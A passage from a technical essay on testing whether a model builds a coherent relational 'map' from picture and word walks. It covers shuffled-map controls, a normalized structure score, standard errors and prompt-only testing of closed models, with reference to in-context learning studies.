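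Xu and colleagues had a similar problem, because scrambling their labels made them false but also put unlike pictures, such as kayaks and hummus, in the same category. So they exchanged whole categories, giving the bird names to pictures of school supplies, for example. These labels were just as false, but the pictures within each category were about as similar as they had been under the true labels. The models scored 51.5 with the exchanged labels and 57.5 with the true ones, which was not a significant difference. Chance was 34.7. Visual similarity therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the labels were true.

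The shuffled-map control serves the same purpose as an unpaired group in conditioning. Such a group kept Pinho and colleagues from mistaking their female mice's general fear for inference. Likewise, if a shuffled-map copy scored as well as the real one, the real one's answers could not count as inference. But while the unpaired group loses a taught link, the shuffled-map copy keeps all the taught pairings, which are all that lookup needs.

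Pinho and colleagues also found that male mice that froze more at the light froze more at the tone, as expected if one response depends on the other. Females showed no such correlation. For the railways, the tester can check whether the model does best on the withheld words whose links it has learned best.

### The structure score

The control gives the bottom of the scale. For the top, another copy of the model trains on the real walks with all seven pairings. It can still misrecognise a drawing or choose the wrong word by mistake, so its accuracy on the same 120 questions is a realistic ceiling. The structure score is then

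structure score = (accuracy − control) / (ceiling − control).

Suppose the model gets 74 of the 120 withheld words right, the control copy 25 and the ceiling copy 114. The accuracies are 0.62, 0.21 and 0.95, so the structure score is

(0.62 − 0.21) / (0.95 − 0.21) = 0.41 / 0.74 = 0.55.

The relations between items gave the model 55% of the possible improvement. A model would get the control score of 0.21 if it chose at random among the three withheld words 63% of the time and chose a taught word otherwise. If the control copy had ruled out the taught words every time, it would have scored 0.33, and the same accuracy of 0.62 would give a structure score of only 0.47.

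*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for activation patching, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Such a score is unreliable when the values that define 0 and 1 are close together. With a control of 0.33 and a ceiling of 0.40, two more correct answers out of 120 would raise the structure score by 0.24.

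If all 120 answers were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 50% would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 0.046.

But the three answers from one railway are not independent. A model that lines up the picture map and the word map correctly gets all three right, and one that has misplaced the junction may get all three wrong. If r is the correlation between two answers from the same railway, the standard error becomes

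√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 2r) / 120).

If r = 1, the three answers are always all right or all wrong, so the tester has only 40 independent results and the standard error is 0.079. If the three copies' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the 0.55 structure score is about 0.07 with independent answers and 0.11 with r = 1.

The tester can average the three answers for each railway and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages without knowing r. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this with 200 random assignments of words to a grid, averaging the scores within each assignment first.

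All 40 railways also share one training run, and a lucky run could raise the scores on all of them. Only repeated runs with different random seeds can show how much the scores vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues used three seeds. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses the same seed for all its experiments, which makes them reproducible but gives no estimate of this variation.

### What the patterns mean

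Three withheld words per railway are too few to distinguish a local map from a complete one, whatever the railway's shape. If a model that knows only each station's immediate neighbours can't distinguish two withheld stations, they must have the same taught neighbours and the same number of withheld ones. The third withheld station is then next to both or neither. Either way, swapping the two would preserve every link, so a model with a complete map couldn't distinguish them either.

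The tester therefore adds 40 more railways to the same training and teaches only one pairing on each, drum with *plenk*. A model that knows only immediate neighbours can identify the kettle, which is next to the drum. It can't tell the ladder, the glove and the clock apart, because each has two neighbours and neither neighbour has a taught word. It also can't tell the shell from the tree, because each has only one neighbour, also without a taught word. It has to guess within each group, so it gets three of the six words right on average.

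The table shows the expected accuracy for each way of answering, assuming the model recognises every drawing and has learned every link it uses. The structure scores are for the railways with four taught pairings and assume a control of 33% (0% for lookup) and a ceiling of 100%.

| Reading | Four taught, three withheld | One taught, six withheld | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0% | 0% | 0 |
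| Elimination | 33% | 17% | 0 |
| Chained associations | 44% | 31% | 0.17 |
| Local neighbourhoods | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Coherent map | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Map that the model can't reach from images | near the control from drawings, up to 100% from written codes | the same | near 0 |

The chaining model goes from a picture to a neighbour with a taught word, and from that word to one of its neighbours. From the drum, it reaches the kettle, then *tovi*, and then guesses between *plenk* and *dasso*. The same happens with the ladder. The shell's only neighbour has no taught word, so the model guesses among all three withheld words. Its expected score is therefore (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 44%. If it also uses the fact that the shell is not next to the kettle, it can rule out *plenk* and *dasso* for the shell, and its expected score rises to 67%.

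Forty railways are too few to distinguish chaining at 44% from elimination at 33% with confidence, because the standard error could be nearly 8 percentage points. The types of error help distinguish them, because a chaining model mostly confuses the drum with the ladder, while a model that eliminates confuses all three objects equally often.

The last row needs one more copy of the model, which also learns a written code for each object, such as "object 12". Half of this copy's picture walks use the codes instead of the drawings. If it can give the withheld word for the code but not for a drawing it recognises, it has a usable map that it can't reach from the image. The codes belong in a separate copy because they let the model do all its inference in text.

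Real models will often mix these strategies. An accuracy of 0.62 could come from perfect answers on 21 railways and control-level answers on the other 19, or from similar partial success on all 40. The first pattern would suggest that the model built some maps and not others. To distinguish the two, the tester should report how many railways had none, one, two or three correct answers.

The distinction between local and coherent maps also holds only when the model answers immediately. A model that reasons in writing can identify the kettle, use it as a landmark to find its neighbours, and continue until it has all six words, using only local links.

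### Testing a closed model through its prompt

If a company lets outsiders prompt a model but not train it or see its internal activity, the tester can put one railway's picture walks, word walks and taught pairings in the prompt and ask for a withheld word. Each railway gets its own prompt, plus a second prompt with scrambled walks as a control. Because there is no training to pay for, the tester can afford to use hundreds of railways.

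The closest published experiments use words alone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a hidden grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk through them. As the walk grew longer, the model gave more total probability to valid next words, and its average embeddings of the words came to form a grid too. In one version, they arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The model learned to follow the new ring, but the usual order of the days remained the stronger pattern in its embeddings, which is another reason to use invented words.

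Park and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model was merely copying from its prompt, because accuracy did not rise as they expected it would if the model copied after one or two sightings. Andy Arditi disagrees in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, a model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple" and always be right that the move is valid. Arditi disabled the 32 components of the network that do most of this copying, and accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40. Disabling 32 random components lowered it only to about 0.85.

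The grid in the embeddings may not be evidence of a map either. Arditi gave each word a random list of numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists to it, and a clear grid appeared. Other components of the network mix each word with the one before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. This doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, but it means a tester can't treat a map-like picture of the embeddings as proof that the model uses a map.

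*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a withheld pairing. Each place on its hidden grid had four words, and a walk through the grid showed one of the four at random at each step. The prompt left out some word-to-word steps but included steps between other words from the same two places. Gemma-2-27B still preferred valid next words on the omitted steps, though less strongly than on steps it had seen. Copying exact steps can't explain that. But the four words at each place had similar meanings, so the model could have copied a step from a similar word, which is a form of lookup that invented words would rule out.

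Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt and found both shapes in Llama's internal activity at once. They also copied activity from a run on one shape into a run on the other, which raised the probability of valid next words even for links that the second run's prompt had never shown. They conclude that the model both copies steps and represents the overall structure. But the first run's prompt may have shown those links, so the copied activity could have carried specific links as well as the general shape. When they added only a general "grid, not ring" direction to the activity, predictions for the unseen links were much harder to change.

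A model may also represent a map without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each walk with examples of a rule, such as naming the word two squares further down, and then asked about a new word. Four open models did badly, although their embeddings reflected the grid. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so it could apply the rule. These models date from 2025, and a railway with seven stations is smaller than the paper's grids of 16 and 25 words, so the results don't predict how a current model would do on the railway.

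Lepori and colleagues also found a shortcut in their easiest task, where the rule was to move one square. Picking any word that had been next to the cue in the walk would be right about 30% of the time on a grid and 50% on a line. The chaining row in the railway table likewise gives the score a shortcut would get.

Pictures make the prompt version harder. *MemRR* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading multimodal models on long conversations in which people refer back to things in earlier images. The best model scored about 0.6 out of 1. To test whether the images were necessary, Lei and colleagues replaced them with captions. On questions about identifying a particular object, the share of answers that earned at least some credit fell from 92% to 53%. The railway tester can replace the drawings with written codes, which, unlike captions, can't lose the detail that distinguishes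 one object from another. If the model succeeds with codes but fails with drawings, the difficulty is in the images.

The prompt version tests only what a model can work out from the prompt, not what it has learned and stored. The checks on direct links test only reading, because the answers are in the prompt. Without access to the embeddings, the tester can't run a matching algorithm on them or patch the model's activity. Lepori and colleagues instead asked the closed models to describe the hidden structure, and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. A stricter version would ask the model to list every link.

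The tester loses the most when the company's model does hidden written reasoning before it answers and the tester can't turn this off. The model may then list the links and solve the railway as a logic puzzle. It would then score 100% even with one taught pairing. The shuffled-map control would still show that the model had used the relations, but the tester could not tell whether it had a coherent map before it started writing.
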